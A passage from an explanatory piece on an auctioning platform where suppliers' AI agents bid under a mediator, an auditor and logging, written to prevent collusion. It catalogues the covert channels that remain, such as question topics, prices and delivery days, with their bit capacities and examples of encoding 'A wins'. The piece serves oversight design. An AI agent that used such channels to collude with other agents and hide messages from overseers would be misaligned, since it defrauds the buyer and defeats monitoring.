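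3. **Bids.** The form has two blanks. The price must be a whole number of thousands from £50,000 to £80,000, and the delivery day must be one of five. A's agent signs the completed form and encrypts it twice, so that opening it takes both the operator's key and the auditor's. No supplier sees another's bid or when it arrived.
4. **Opening.** After the deadline, the operator and the auditor open the bids together. The operator checks A's signature and asks A's system whether the delegation is still valid. It sends the terms to the city under its own signature, and the auditor keeps the originals.
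5. **Award.** The city's agent accepts the lowest price. The city publishes the winner, the price and the delivery day, and the regulator receives every bid.
6. **Records.** Software outside the agents logs each step, and the auditor stores a copy of the latest hash every hour.

Letting the operator replace A's signature with its own requires less trust than letting a mediator reword text. The form allows only one way to write each offer, so the auditor can compare the original with what the city received, character by character. A's signature could carry a hidden message, but it reaches neither B nor the city's agent. If the city has to prove the contract in court, the auditor can produce A's signature.

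The drawback of this design is that the city can't negotiate, so A can't offer a discount for a later delivery or propose 600 tonnes now and 400 in January. But if the city's agent negotiated with both suppliers, what it said to B could depend on what it had heard from A, and A's agent could use that to send B a message.

To rig this tender through their agents, the suppliers need one of the signals that remain:

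| Remaining signal | Who can read it, and when | Capacity | What it would take to close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The topic of a free-text question | All suppliers, before they bid | 3 bits with eight plausible topics | Refusing unusual questions |
| The winner's price and delivery day | Everyone, after the award | Up to 7.3 bits | Keeping public contracts secret |
| The price and day in a losing bid | The city's agent, after the deadline | Up to 7.3 bits | Showing the city only the winning bid |
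| A decision not to bid | The city, and rivals if they can infer it | 1 bit | Forcing suppliers to bid |
| A phone call, an email or another platform | The partner, at any time | No practical limit | Nothing the platform can do |

The free-text question is the most serious gap on the platform itself, because B's agent can read the signal in time to change its bid. A question about storage could mean "A wins", and a question about lorry access could mean "B wins". The mediator will reword the question but has to keep its topic, or the answer will be useless. The operator doesn't say who asked, but if there are only two suppliers, B knows it was A.

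The contract is published too late for the suppliers to use it to collude on the current tender, but it can carry the five bits they could use to arrange the next one if both can estimate A's price. Signalling through the price costs money because each step is £1,000. Signalling through the delivery day, which carries up to 2.3 bits, may cost the winner almost nothing, so the city could prevent it by choosing the day itself.

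A bid form can't stop two sales managers from agreeing on prices in person. Suppliers that settled years ago on taking turns to win contracts don't need to signal at all, and neither do two pricing agents that have each learned to avoid a price war. In these cases the messages contain no evidence of collusion, so the overseer has to rely on the bids, the suppliers' costs and whatever an insider is willing to disclose.
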